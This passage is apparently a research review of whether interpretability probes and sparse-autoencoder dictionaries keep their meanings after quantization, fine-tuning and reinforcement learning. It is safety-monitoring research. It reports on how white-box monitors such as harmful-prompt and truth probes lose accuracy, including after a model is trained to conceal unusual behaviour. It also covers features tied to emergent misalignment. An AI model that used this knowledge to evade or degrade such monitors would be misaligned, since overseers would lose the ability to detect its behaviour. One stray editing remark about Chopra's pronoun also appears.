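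Duan applied the frozen probes after twelve different updates. Five were forms of quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Quantization doesn't train the model towards anything new, so it serves as a control for small numerical changes. Three were low-rank adapters, trained for general instruction-following, safety and removing personal information from text, and another three were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, here a safety adapter trained on top of a quantized model.

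Each combination of model, probe type, update, layer and training sample counts as one cell, and the benchmark has 2,520 of them. For each cell Duan computed

$$\Delta\mathrm{AUC} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{updated model}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{original model}}$$

on the same held-out prompts. A change of −0.05 or worse counts as a big drop, and an AUC below 0.70 after the update counts as an operational failure. Duan fixed both criteria before the full run and included only probes that had started at 0.75 or higher.

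Quantization caused a big drop in 1.9% of its 840 cells and no operational failures. Ordinary adapters, merged or not, caused a big drop in 43% of cells, and QLoRA did in 54%. All three adapter methods pushed 13.75% of cells below 0.70. The contrast in big drops held at every cutoff from −0.03 to −0.07, with quantization below 7% of cells and every adapter method above 35%.

The evidence is less broad than it looks from the number of cells. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model. The five training samples behind each set of probes overlap heavily. Merging an adapter also barely changes the model, so merged and unmerged adapters failed in nearly the same cells. Duan did retrain the safety adapter with other random seeds, and the median losses differed by at most 0.024.

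### A sevenfold spread between probes

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change | Cells with a big drop | Cells below 0.70 | Approximate separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% | 31% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% | 12% |
| XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% | 8% |

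These figures pool quantization and fine-tuning. The probe for personal information had big drops about seven times as often as the XSTest probe, partly because AUC is a compressed scale near 1. Under the two-cloud model that links AUC to separation, a fall from 0.848 to 0.798 in the personal-information probe means losing 19% of the separation between the classes, while a fall from 0.993 to 0.943 in the XSTest probe means losing 35%. If rotation alone caused the loss, a big drop would require a turn of about 36° for the personal-information probe and about 50° for the XSTest probe. The table's last column converts the median changes in the same way. On that scale the spread is still about fourfold, so the compression of AUC doesn't fully explain why the personal-information probe was more fragile.

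Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, close to the surface of the text, and that the model may encode it in low-variance directions that training easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model to handle such information differently. That training can't be the whole explanation, because in a smaller set of cells the probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including updates for safety.

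Small AUC losses can matter a lot for a detector that has to avoid false alarms. At a threshold that lets only 1% of negative examples trigger the high-stakes probe, the median share of positive examples it catches falls by 12 percentage points, although its median AUC falls by only 0.014.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results of Tsatsos and Duan are closer than they first appear. In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The distinctions had not become easier to read, so the drop in AUC showed the full loss from using an outdated direction. Tsatsos started from base models, before post-training, and the successors separated the distinctions more clearly, which masked this loss. It is fairer to compare Duan's median loss of 0.037 under ordinary adapters with Tsatsos's average gap of 0.020 between frozen and refitted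 probes. Duan's loss is still about twice as large.

The amount of training doesn't explain the remaining difference. DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000 long examples and Duan trained only small adapters, yet the probes degraded more in Duan's study. The choice of layer doesn't explain much either. Tsatsos picked the layer where a simple classifier worked best, while Duan used six fixed layers, but when Tsatsos applied a simple frozen classifier at every layer, the largest drop in performance was 0.030.

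A more plausible cause is the token position the probes read. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt. Duan used only the final token of a prompt in chat format, where the model is about to begin its answer. Fine-tuning on answers acts directly on that position, and averaging over eight tokens may also smooth out some of the change. Duan's probes on the answers themselves lost more, 0.082 compared with 0.030 for matching probes on the prompts. This fits the explanation, but neither study varied the position while holding everything else fixed.

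The two studies also differ in subject matter. Tsatsos trained only on XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probe was the most stable of the four. The XSTest distinction may therefore be robust, and the two studies may agree wherever they overlap.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found evidence against this. They repeated Duan's test on XSTest with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, using the same six layers, and fine-tuned each model on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The AUC of frozen probes fell by 4.8 to 8.1 points (one point is 0.01) on the 7B model and by 8.0 to 9.8 points on the 3B model. Quantization lowered AUC by less than half a point on the 7B model but by up to 3.6 points on the 3B model, mostly in one layer.

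Duan measured a median loss of about half a point for the XSTest probe, pooled over both models and all updates, while Bakker and Louizos measured average losses of about five to eight points after fine-tuning the 7B model. Part of the gap may come from comparing a median with a mean, since one badly affected layer raises the mean loss but hardly moves the median. The fine-tuning data also differed. A small amount of fine-tuning can still damage the XSTest probe, so the label's stability in Duan's benchmark doesn't hold in general.

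### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict the damage without examining the updated model. The predictors used facts about the update, such as its type and the layer concerned, and properties of the original probe, such as its AUC and the distance between the two classes. Duan compared them with simple lookup tables that give the average loss in similar cases. Both were scored by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 if they are identical.

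| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One type of probe | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two models | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The learned predictors beat the tables by more than the 0.05 that Duan had required in advance, except when predicting results for a model absent from their training data. The model, probe type, update and layer accounted for most of their success. A predictor given only these four inputs reached 0.67 in ordinary cross-validation, compared with 0.70 when given every input. Such predictions can help someone decide which probes to retest first, but two models are too few to show that the predictors would work for a third.

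### Repairing a probe without labels

Refitting a probe requires new labelled examples, or at least new activations for the old ones. Duan instead ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models and fitted a map $A$ from the updated model's activations $\phi'$ back to the original model's. The frozen probe then scored $A\phi'$. Of 216 test cells, 111 needed repair by Duan's criteria, and the map was sufficient in all 111.

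A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought it back above 0.70. This standard was lenient, and typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random maps and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement depends on the real correspondence between the two models.

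If the map is linear, a successfully repaired probe is a different direction, $A^\top w$, in the updated model. The result supports Duan's view that fine-tuning usually moves the information rather than erasing it, but it also confirms that the label on $w$ itself failed.

A repaired probe may also reflect the original model's representation rather than the updated model's. Suppose the original model's activations marked questions about drug doses as harmful, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to treat them as harmless. A good map might reconstruct the old activations from whatever the updated model still encodes about the prompt, and the repaired probe would then flag the questions as before. That could be useful for a filter, but the probe's output would not show how the updated model represents the questions.

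### Coordinates based on other examples

Bakker and Louizos propose a different kind of probe that may need no repair. They choose a fixed set of example prompts $a_1, \dots, a_k$, called anchors, and describe every new prompt $x$ by its angles to them:

$$R(x) = \big[\theta(g(x), g(a_1)), \dots, \theta(g(x), g(a_k))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between two vectors. In the version they recommend, $g(x)$ joins the activations from several layers into one long vector. The probe receives only the list of angles, not the activations.

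After the same refusal fine-tuning, these probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 AUC points on the 7B model and 3.3 to 4.2 on the 3B model, less than half the losses of ordinary probes. The anchors alone don't seem to be enough. When Bakker and Louizos used anchors on one layer at a time, the probes did somewhat better than ordinary ones on the 3B model but generally worse on the 7B model, losing up to 13 points. Combining layers may therefore account for much of the benefit. Testing an ordinary probe on the same combined layers would help separate the effect of the anchors from the effect of combining layers.

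In these experiments, the anchors' activations came from the original model, so the method's results cannot be explained by an update moving anchors and new prompts together and keeping the angles between them constant. Recomputing the anchors' activations with the updated model gave the multi-layer probes no consistent benefit and sometimes made them worse. With the original anchors, $R$ is a fixed function of the new prompt's activations, so the result is still a frozen probe, but with a different functional form. It tests whether a pattern across several layers keeps its meaning. Even if the pattern does, a single labelled direction within it could lose its own meaning.

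Recomputed anchors also allow a probe to be carried between models with no common ancestor. A probe trained on one model to identify the correct answer to multiple-choice trivia worked almost as well on others for two of the three question sets. Transfer failed in other cases. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem were near chance on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at 0.52, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. Successful transfer is evidence that two models organise information similarly, but it can't show that a component kept its label, because the models have no component in common.

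Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary frozen probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and equally long activation vectors. In their main trivia and safety tests, the probes performed at chance, so matching dimensions are not enough for a probe to work on another model. The high scores in Tsatsos's experiment reflect directions that the successors inherited from their base models. This fits an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). According to Tsatsos, they found directions that detected hidden triggers in several models trained from the same base, but these directions did not carry over to models with a different base.

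### Truth, refusal and changed beliefs

Some meanings survive post-training better than others. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar in both. Interventions with the base model's direction still worked in the post-trained model, which is evidence that the model uses this direction and not just that a probe can read it. The refusal direction had changed, and the base model's version transferred only to a limited extent. A likely reason is that predicting ordinary text already rewards a model for distinguishing true from false statements, whereas models mostly learn when to refuse during post-training.

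This is consistent with Tsatsos's results, because recognising a harmful request is different from refusing it. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), Shrivastava and Holtzman studied information that chat models decline to give. Tsatsos reports their finding that linear probes trained on base models often transfer to the instruction-tuned versions. Post-training seems able to add a refusal while leaving the underlying knowledge readable in much the same place.

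Further training is a harder test for truth probes when it deliberately changes what a model believes. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on sets of about 40,000 synthetic documents describing an invented company and the unusual behaviour of its AI system. They compared native training, which fine-tunes the post-trained model directly, with grafting, which trains an adapter on the base model and then adds the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model.

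Before this training, they fitted truth probes on the post-trained models with 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. The frozen probes stayed accurate on plain statements of this kind after native training, with an average AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Qwen and 0.91 to 0.99 for Llama, depending on the behaviour. On the unmodified models the probes had scored 1.00, which is also their score on their own training statements. On a type of statement they had not seen, they had averaged 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama.

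Nutter and colleagues then used the same probes to distinguish real people, places and things from fictional or made-up ones, with statements such as "Harry Potter exists in the real world". The last two rows below show alternative second stages of training, in which the model learned to conceal its unusual behaviour.

| Stage | Qwen, native | Qwen, grafted | Llama, native | Llama, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
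| Unmodified model | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| After the synthetic documents | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Then concealment, preference-based | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Then concealment, supervised | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

In one model, the same set of probes kept almost all of its accuracy on general facts but lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on questions about existence. More training did not always cause more damage, since supervised concealment training left Qwen's score above its starting point.

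It is unclear whether the label "true statement" failed here. The natively trained Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. If the probe measures what the model treats as true, it should score the claim that Harry Potter is real higher after this training, and its AUC should fall because the answer key is based on real-world facts. "Statement the model treats as true" would then still be an accurate label, although "true statement" would not.

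The details only partly support this reading. In Qwen's answers, the average probability that a made-up thing was real rose from about 6% to 60% after native training, while the average for real things stayed at about 91%. The frozen probe's figure for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%, and its figure for real things fell from 76% to 60%. So the probe did not simply follow the model's new beliefs, and some of the lost accuracy probably comes from a poorer fit between the probe and the activations. A clearer test would also score the probe against the model's answers.

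### Frozen probes during pretraining

Labels can also become outdated during pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small networks that predict from a model's hidden activations whether it will answer a question correctly, and applied them unchanged to later checkpoints. A probe trained on the 200,000-step checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had an AUC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one, more than a million steps later. On Apertus-8B, another open model, the earliest probe's AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by the final checkpoint, where a refitted probe reached 0.786.

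These probes are small transformers that use every layer, so we can learn little about single directions from the results. Linear probes barely worked for this task even without a change of checkpoint, averaging 0.58. Some questions are also hard for every checkpoint, so a probe that recognises hard questions would keep a good AUC even if it didn't measure the model's current ability.

Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, which reduced its average score on the tasks from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, and its AUC only from 0.79 to 0.76. The probe still ranked the questions fairly well, but its predictions did not reflect most of the model's decline.

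### When the probe fails but the label may not have

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a fixed probe can lose its validity when further training penalises what it reads. A probe can also fail without further training. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of Gemma 2 2B fixed and changed only the context accompanying the input. One of their controls was a padding prompt as long as the useful prompts but not optimised for the task. It changed the model's activations, made probes transfer less well and lowered task performance.

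The weights were identical, so the padding can't have changed what any component computes from a given input. The frozen probe did worse because it had learned to separate the classes in one context and was then tested in another. The label had this limit from the beginning. If only the tests of a later checkpoint had included padding, the probe's worse performance would have looked like damage from training.

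Nutter and colleagues' truth probes were also sensitive to context, though less so. On the unmodified Qwen3-14B, their average AUC was 1.00 for plain statements but 0.97 with a system prompt that introduced the model as the fictional AI. After native training, the scores were about 0.98 and 0.87. A researcher who tested the original model on plain statements and the trained model with the system prompt would measure a loss of about 0.13, of which 0.03 comes from the system prompt rather than training.

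Chat formats make this mistake easy because developers normally run base models on raw text and chat models with special markers around each message. Tsatsos avoided the problem by giving both models the same tokens, which meant testing the chat models outside their usual format. To test a chat model in its normal format, a researcher can run the old probe on the base model with the same markers added, then count only the further drop in the probe's performance on the chat model as an effect of training.

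## One sparse dictionary applied to later checkpoints

A sparse dictionary provides tens of thousands of labelled directions, compared with the single label of a linear probe. Researchers can apply the dictionary unchanged to a later checkpoint, as they do with a frozen probe, and several groups have done so to find out what further training changes.

### How a dictionary gets its features and labels

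A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary by trying to rebuild a model's activations. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common version, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$ and then into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

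The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are offsets. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features with $k = 100$, so each reconstruction used about 0.15% of the dictionary's entries. This limit pushes features to specialise. Other versions let the number of active features vary, either by penalising total activation or by giving each feature a threshold below which it stays at zero.

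Like a unit, a feature has two sets of weights. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ governs when it is active, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label describes the row. They steer a model with the column, by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations.

The dictionary's training loss doesn't use labels, so the features have to be labeled afterwards. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo five texts that strongly activated a feature and asked it to explain the feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on 20 strongly activating texts. Since the feature is active in all of these texts, a score based on the predictions can't show whether the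 explanation also fits many texts on which the feature is inactive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes scores that use both activating and non-activating texts.

Some published labels are wrong even for the model they were written for. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles.

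A researcher can keep the dictionary fixed by running the later checkpoint on some text and passing its activations through the original encoder and decoder. Each feature then has the same weights for both checkpoints, so it is clear which feature is which. A feature's label can still become false, because the later checkpoint may activate that feature strongly on quite different texts.

### Transfer of reconstruction

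The first question researchers asked was whether an old dictionary could still reconstruct a successor's activations. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate dictionaries on the base and chat versions of three models, each at a middle layer, and then applied each dictionary to the other version. They reported the loss recovered,

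$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{dict}}}{L_0 - L}$$

where $L$ is the model's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{dict}}$ is its loss when the dictionary's approximations replace the activations, and $L_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. These are the results for the chat models on ordinary web text and similar documents:

| Chat model | Dictionary from | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
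|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | base model | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base model | 18 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base model | 219 | 25.32% | below zero |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 60 | 99.40% | 79.1% |

On Mistral-7B the two dictionaries score almost equally well on loss recovered, partly because the measure is lenient. It compares each dictionary with replacing the whole layer's activations with zeros, which raises Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so almost any approximation scores well. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unrealistic. The base dictionary left 39% of the variance unexplained, about a quarter more than the chat model's own dictionary. On Qwen, the base dictionary recovered more of the loss even though it explained much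 less of the variance.

These figures also leave out the tokens with the largest activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Including them lowered the variance explained by the base dictionary on Mistral to 32%. Training the old dictionary on another 5 million tokens from the chat model largely fixed this, compared with the 800 million used to train a new one. But the extra training can change the features, and Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the updated features were still interpretable.

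The base dictionary failed on Gemma v1 2B, where its approximations were worse than using the average activation every time. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat versions. This explanation is plausible but rests on one model. The failure doesn't seem to extend to the whole Gemma family, because Galichin and colleagues later found that dictionaries transferred well on two Gemma 2 models.

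### Why reconstruction says little about labels

A "legal text" feature can start responding to polite refusals without raising the reconstruction error, because reconstruction depends on whether the dictionary contains the right directions, not on which texts they appear in. If the feature has direction $d$ and fine-tuning trains the model to add $5d$ to its activations whenever it writes a refusal, the encoder activates the feature, the decoder returns $5d$, and the dictionary reconstructs refusals as accurately as it does contracts.

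Even a feature that stopped working completely would barely change the average unexplained variance. If the feature is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens, losing it raises the average by only 0.005 percentage points.

Poor reconstruction doesn't show that a feature's label is false. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, at right angles to the feature's encoder weights, the reconstruction gets worse but the feature's score stays the same. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* compared features as well as reconstruction, and its results for Gemma-2b suggest that some features can transfer even when the dictionary as a whole performs poorly.

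### Similar reconstruction from different features

Galichin and colleagues separated the effect of further training from the effect of the text, using dictionaries trained on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat conversations, still on the base model, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%. Most of the 7–8% increase therefore came from the change in text rather than further training. Unexplained variance rose very little at either step for the Qwen dictionaries, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

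They then compared which features were active in each base model and its chat version. They ran both models on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine below 0.9, which was 13–17% of tokens depending on depth. For these tokens, the intersection over union of the two models' active features was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, the two models shared between 18 and 67.

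Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts. Their measurements show that the old dictionary can describe both models while using different features for the same token. But they chose the tokens on which the models differed most, so the two models probably share more features on typical tokens. They also did not check whether the labels of the newly active features fitted the text. For example, the label "instructions" may still be accurate if its feature becomes active on a recipe, but probably not if it becomes active on a weather report.

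In their case study of refusals in Gemma 2 2B, they ranked features separately for the base and chat models, by how much more active each feature was on harmful than on harmless instructions. Only five features appeared in both top-64 lists. A direction built from the chat model's 64 features controlled refusals fairly well. Removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, and adding it produced refusals to about half of harmless prompts. A direction built from the base model's 64 features was much weaker. Removing it left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

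This is good evidence that the chat model uses features from the old dictionary to refuse, but weaker evidence that training caused all of the difference between the two lists. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat template and the base model's at a plain line break. Some features could have differed because of the format alone, as happens with frozen probes.

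### Small changes that a dictionary magnifies

Chopra's *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* used fixed dictionaries to study four separate fine-tuning runs. Each run started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, and the dictionaries came from that same model. Three runs used 2,000 examples each, one on logical inference, one on school mathematics and one on refusing harmful requests. The fourth used 50 examples of calling software tools. Chopra compared the model's activations on held-out texts before and after fine-tuning.

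| Fine-tuning task | Cosine of raw activations, layer 22 | Cosine of feature activations, layer 22 | Cosine of feature activations, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.874 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 | 0.894 |
| Refusals | 0.980 | 0.707 | 0.898 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 | 0.949 |

Chopra concludes that the stability of the raw activations hides a substantial change. This is plausible, because a raw cosine can be misleadingly high. Suppose 96% of the squared length of every activation vector comes from a part that is the same for all texts. Fine-tuning could replace the rest with something unrelated, and the cosine would still be 0.96.

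But a dictionary can also exaggerate small changes. The Gemma dictionaries set a feature's activation to zero when its score is below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the score falls from 1.02 to 0.98, the activation drops from 1.02 to zero, so a 4% change in the score becomes a 100% change in the activation. To tell how much of the cosine's fall to 0.557 came from this effect, we would need to know how far it falls when the model changes slightly without learning anything new. Duan's probe benchmark used quantization as this kind of control, but Chopra's study has no equivalent.

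Chopra also looked for the features that fine-tuning disrupted most. He or she is not specified in the source, so the paragraph names Chopra directly: Chopra found the main directions in which activations had moved, shifted the original activations along them, and recorded which features switched on or off. The feature labels came from the public site Neuronpedia. Features labelled as code made up 40% of the disrupted features at layer 22 after training on logical inference and 25% after training on mathematics, although neither task involved programming. Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features.

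These percentages come from very small samples. The analysis kept ten features for each unusual direction, so 40% means four out of ten and 25% means five out of 20. The labels may also have been too narrow from the start. A feature labelled "code" might respond to brackets or numbered steps, and it would be no surprise if training on mathematics changed it.

The same counting rule also affects Chopra's finding that training on refusals changes early layers unusually strongly. The evidence for this is that 30 features flipped at layer 7 and only ten at layer 22. Each direction that passed the cutoff contributed ten features, so these totals reflect three directions passing at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

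In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and measured how much each feature's activation changed at layer 25. The changes were concentrated in few features, with the 100 that changed most accounting for 25% of the total. The most changed features matter for mathematics, since setting them to zero quickly destroyed the model's performance on it, while setting random features to zero did little harm. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether these features kept their meanings. They relied on an earlier observation, from the release of the Gemma 2 dictionaries, that a feature usually represents similar concepts after fine-tuning.

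### Does every change in the output come from the model?

Chopra argues that because a fixed dictionary cannot adapt to the later checkpoint, any change in its output must reflect "a genuine representational shift". This is correct in the narrow sense that, with the same text and numerical precision, a different output requires different activations. But a change in a feature's output doesn't show that the feature has a new meaning, or even that the model changed in anything related to the feature's label.

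In a TopK dictionary, a feature's activation can change even when its own score does not. Let $k = 2$ and suppose three features have scores of 5, 4 and 3.9, so the third is inactive. If fine-tuning lowers only the second score, to 3.8, the third feature enters the top two and its activation jumps from 0 to 3.9.

Features also overlap, because a dictionary has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Suppose chat training adds a new vector of length 10 to the model's activations on every answer, and this vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the encoder weights of the "legal text" feature. If those weights have length 1, the feature's score rises by 2 on every answer, which may be enough to activate it. If it does, the label "legal text" no longer describes well when the feature is active, even though the model hasn't started to treat its answers as legal text.

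Zhang and colleagues' work shows that large changes can occur without training. They put worked solutions from the training set into the original model's prompt and again ranked the features by how much they changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. Changing the prompt does not change the weights, so no component can have acquired a new function in that experiment. The overlap suggests that part of the shift after fine-tuning also occurs without components acquiring new functions. The fine-tuned model may process any question as if worked mathematics had come before it, with the features responding to that context as they did before fine-tuning.

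The dictionary's output can also stay the same when the model has changed, because the dictionary misses part of every activation. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* studied whether activations reveal that a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. On Pythia models, detectors did worse when they used the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, but they recovered much of the lost signal from the part the dictionary left out.

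### A shared dictionary for reinforcement learning

If the old dictionary describes the successor poorly, researchers can train a new one on both models. Du, Tang and colleagues did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They trained one dictionary of 12,288 features on activations from 13 checkpoints, including the starting model, and then held it fixed. Each feature therefore has the same direction in every checkpoint, whereas a crosscoder gives it a separate direction in each model. The shared dictionary can include features that appear only late in training. However, it can't be built until the later checkpoints exist, so it doesn't directly test whether labels assigned before that training survive.

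The changes were small, gradual and concentrated in about ten features, and they were much larger near the output. The biggest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer. By the final checkpoint, the overlap between the active features and the original ones had fallen from 1 to 0.716, which Du and colleagues describe as a turnover of about 28%. The overlap is again an intersection over union, so that figure overstates the share of features replaced. The dictionary allows 32 active features at a time, and two sets of 32 with an overlap of 0.716 have about 27 in common, so only about five were replaced.

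The dictionary left 52% of the layer's variance unexplained at the start and 54% at the end. The small change is reassuring, but the dictionary did not explain more than half of the variance throughout.

The features that became more active mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks, mathematical delimiters and the start of a new step, though some responded to arithmetic operators. To test these features, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the starting model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% reached by reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, so the directions mainly improved formatting, as expected from their labels.

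When Du and colleagues removed a set of features they associated with arithmetic from the trained model, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, but its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. Removing a set of formatting features changed the mathematics accuracy by less than one point. Such specific damage is the kind of evidence needed to claim that the model uses these features for arithmetic, and it shows that the label "arithmetic" suited them after reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues report no matching experiment on the starting model, so we can't tell whether the features had the same role before.

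### Reading misaligned models with an older dictionary

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad material, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied this effect with a dictionary of 2.1 million features trained on the base model of GPT-4o. They applied the dictionary unchanged to the post-trained GPT-4o and to versions fine-tuned on bad advice, so it had to work across OpenAI's whole post-training process as well as the additional fine-tuning.

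They ranked features by how much more active they became on 44 prompts, then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. They labelled the most effective one "toxic persona" because it responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts asking the model to play such a character. Adding its direction to GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in its average activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. Its activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the behavioural test found no misalignment at that level.

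This feature's label still worked on the later checkpoints for description, detection and control. But Wang and colleagues selected the feature from 2.1 million because it worked, so we can infer little from its success about how often an ordinary label survives. It was also an imperfect detector, since some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave a few mildly misaligned answers, often bordering on incoherent, without strongly activating the feature. Wang and colleagues warn that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

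In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open models with public dictionaries. Only 7–27% of features showed any change in average activation after fine-tuning, but the researchers measured activations on just 44 prompts, so the other features were not necessarily stable. A feature for cricket scores or Portuguese verbs would probably be inactive on all 44 prompts in every model, so its measured change would be zero even if its meaning had changed.

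Their steering experiments provide more evidence about labels. The researchers took the 200 features whose activation had risen most in each of three training domains. They then used the labels to choose about 30 candidates per model, looking for themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. About 20% of the candidates produced misalignment when the researchers added them to an aligned model. For comparison, they also steered with 50 random features from the same pool.

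| Model | Average misalignment, chosen by label | Average misalignment, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The labels were therefore informative about what the directions do. The other 80% of candidates failed, but their labels may still be accurate, since a feature can detect manipulative text without making the model manipulative. Results on the misaligned models were mixed. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature labelled "Megalomaniacal Declarations" reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three domains, but subtracting the strongest feature in Qwen did not. Steering tests only the decoder direction, so these experiments don't show whether the features still respond to the texts their labels describe.

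### Scoring the old labels again

Researchers can test whether a feature's old label still fits the successor by giving a language model the label and a set of texts and asking it to predict where the feature should be active. They then run the successor on the same texts, pass its activations through the fixed dictionary, and compare the feature's actual activations with the predictions. Running the same comparison twice on the base model gives the retest baseline, which shows how much the results vary without further training.

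None of these studies ran this test. Kissane et al. left comparing individual features to future work, and Galichin et al. counted active features without scoring their labels. Both Chopra and Vetter et al. used existing labels to interpret what had changed, which assumes the labels were still right.

The test set needs texts that activate the feature in the fine-tuned model as well as texts that activated it in the base model. Suppose the "legal text" feature was active on 100 legal documents in a large collection, and after fine-tuning it is active on the same 100 and also on 300 polite refusals. If the test set contained only the legal documents and some random web pages, the label would get a perfect score on both models. With the refusals included, only a quarter of the texts that activate the feature in the fine-tuned model fit the label, and its F1 score on that model falls to 0.4.

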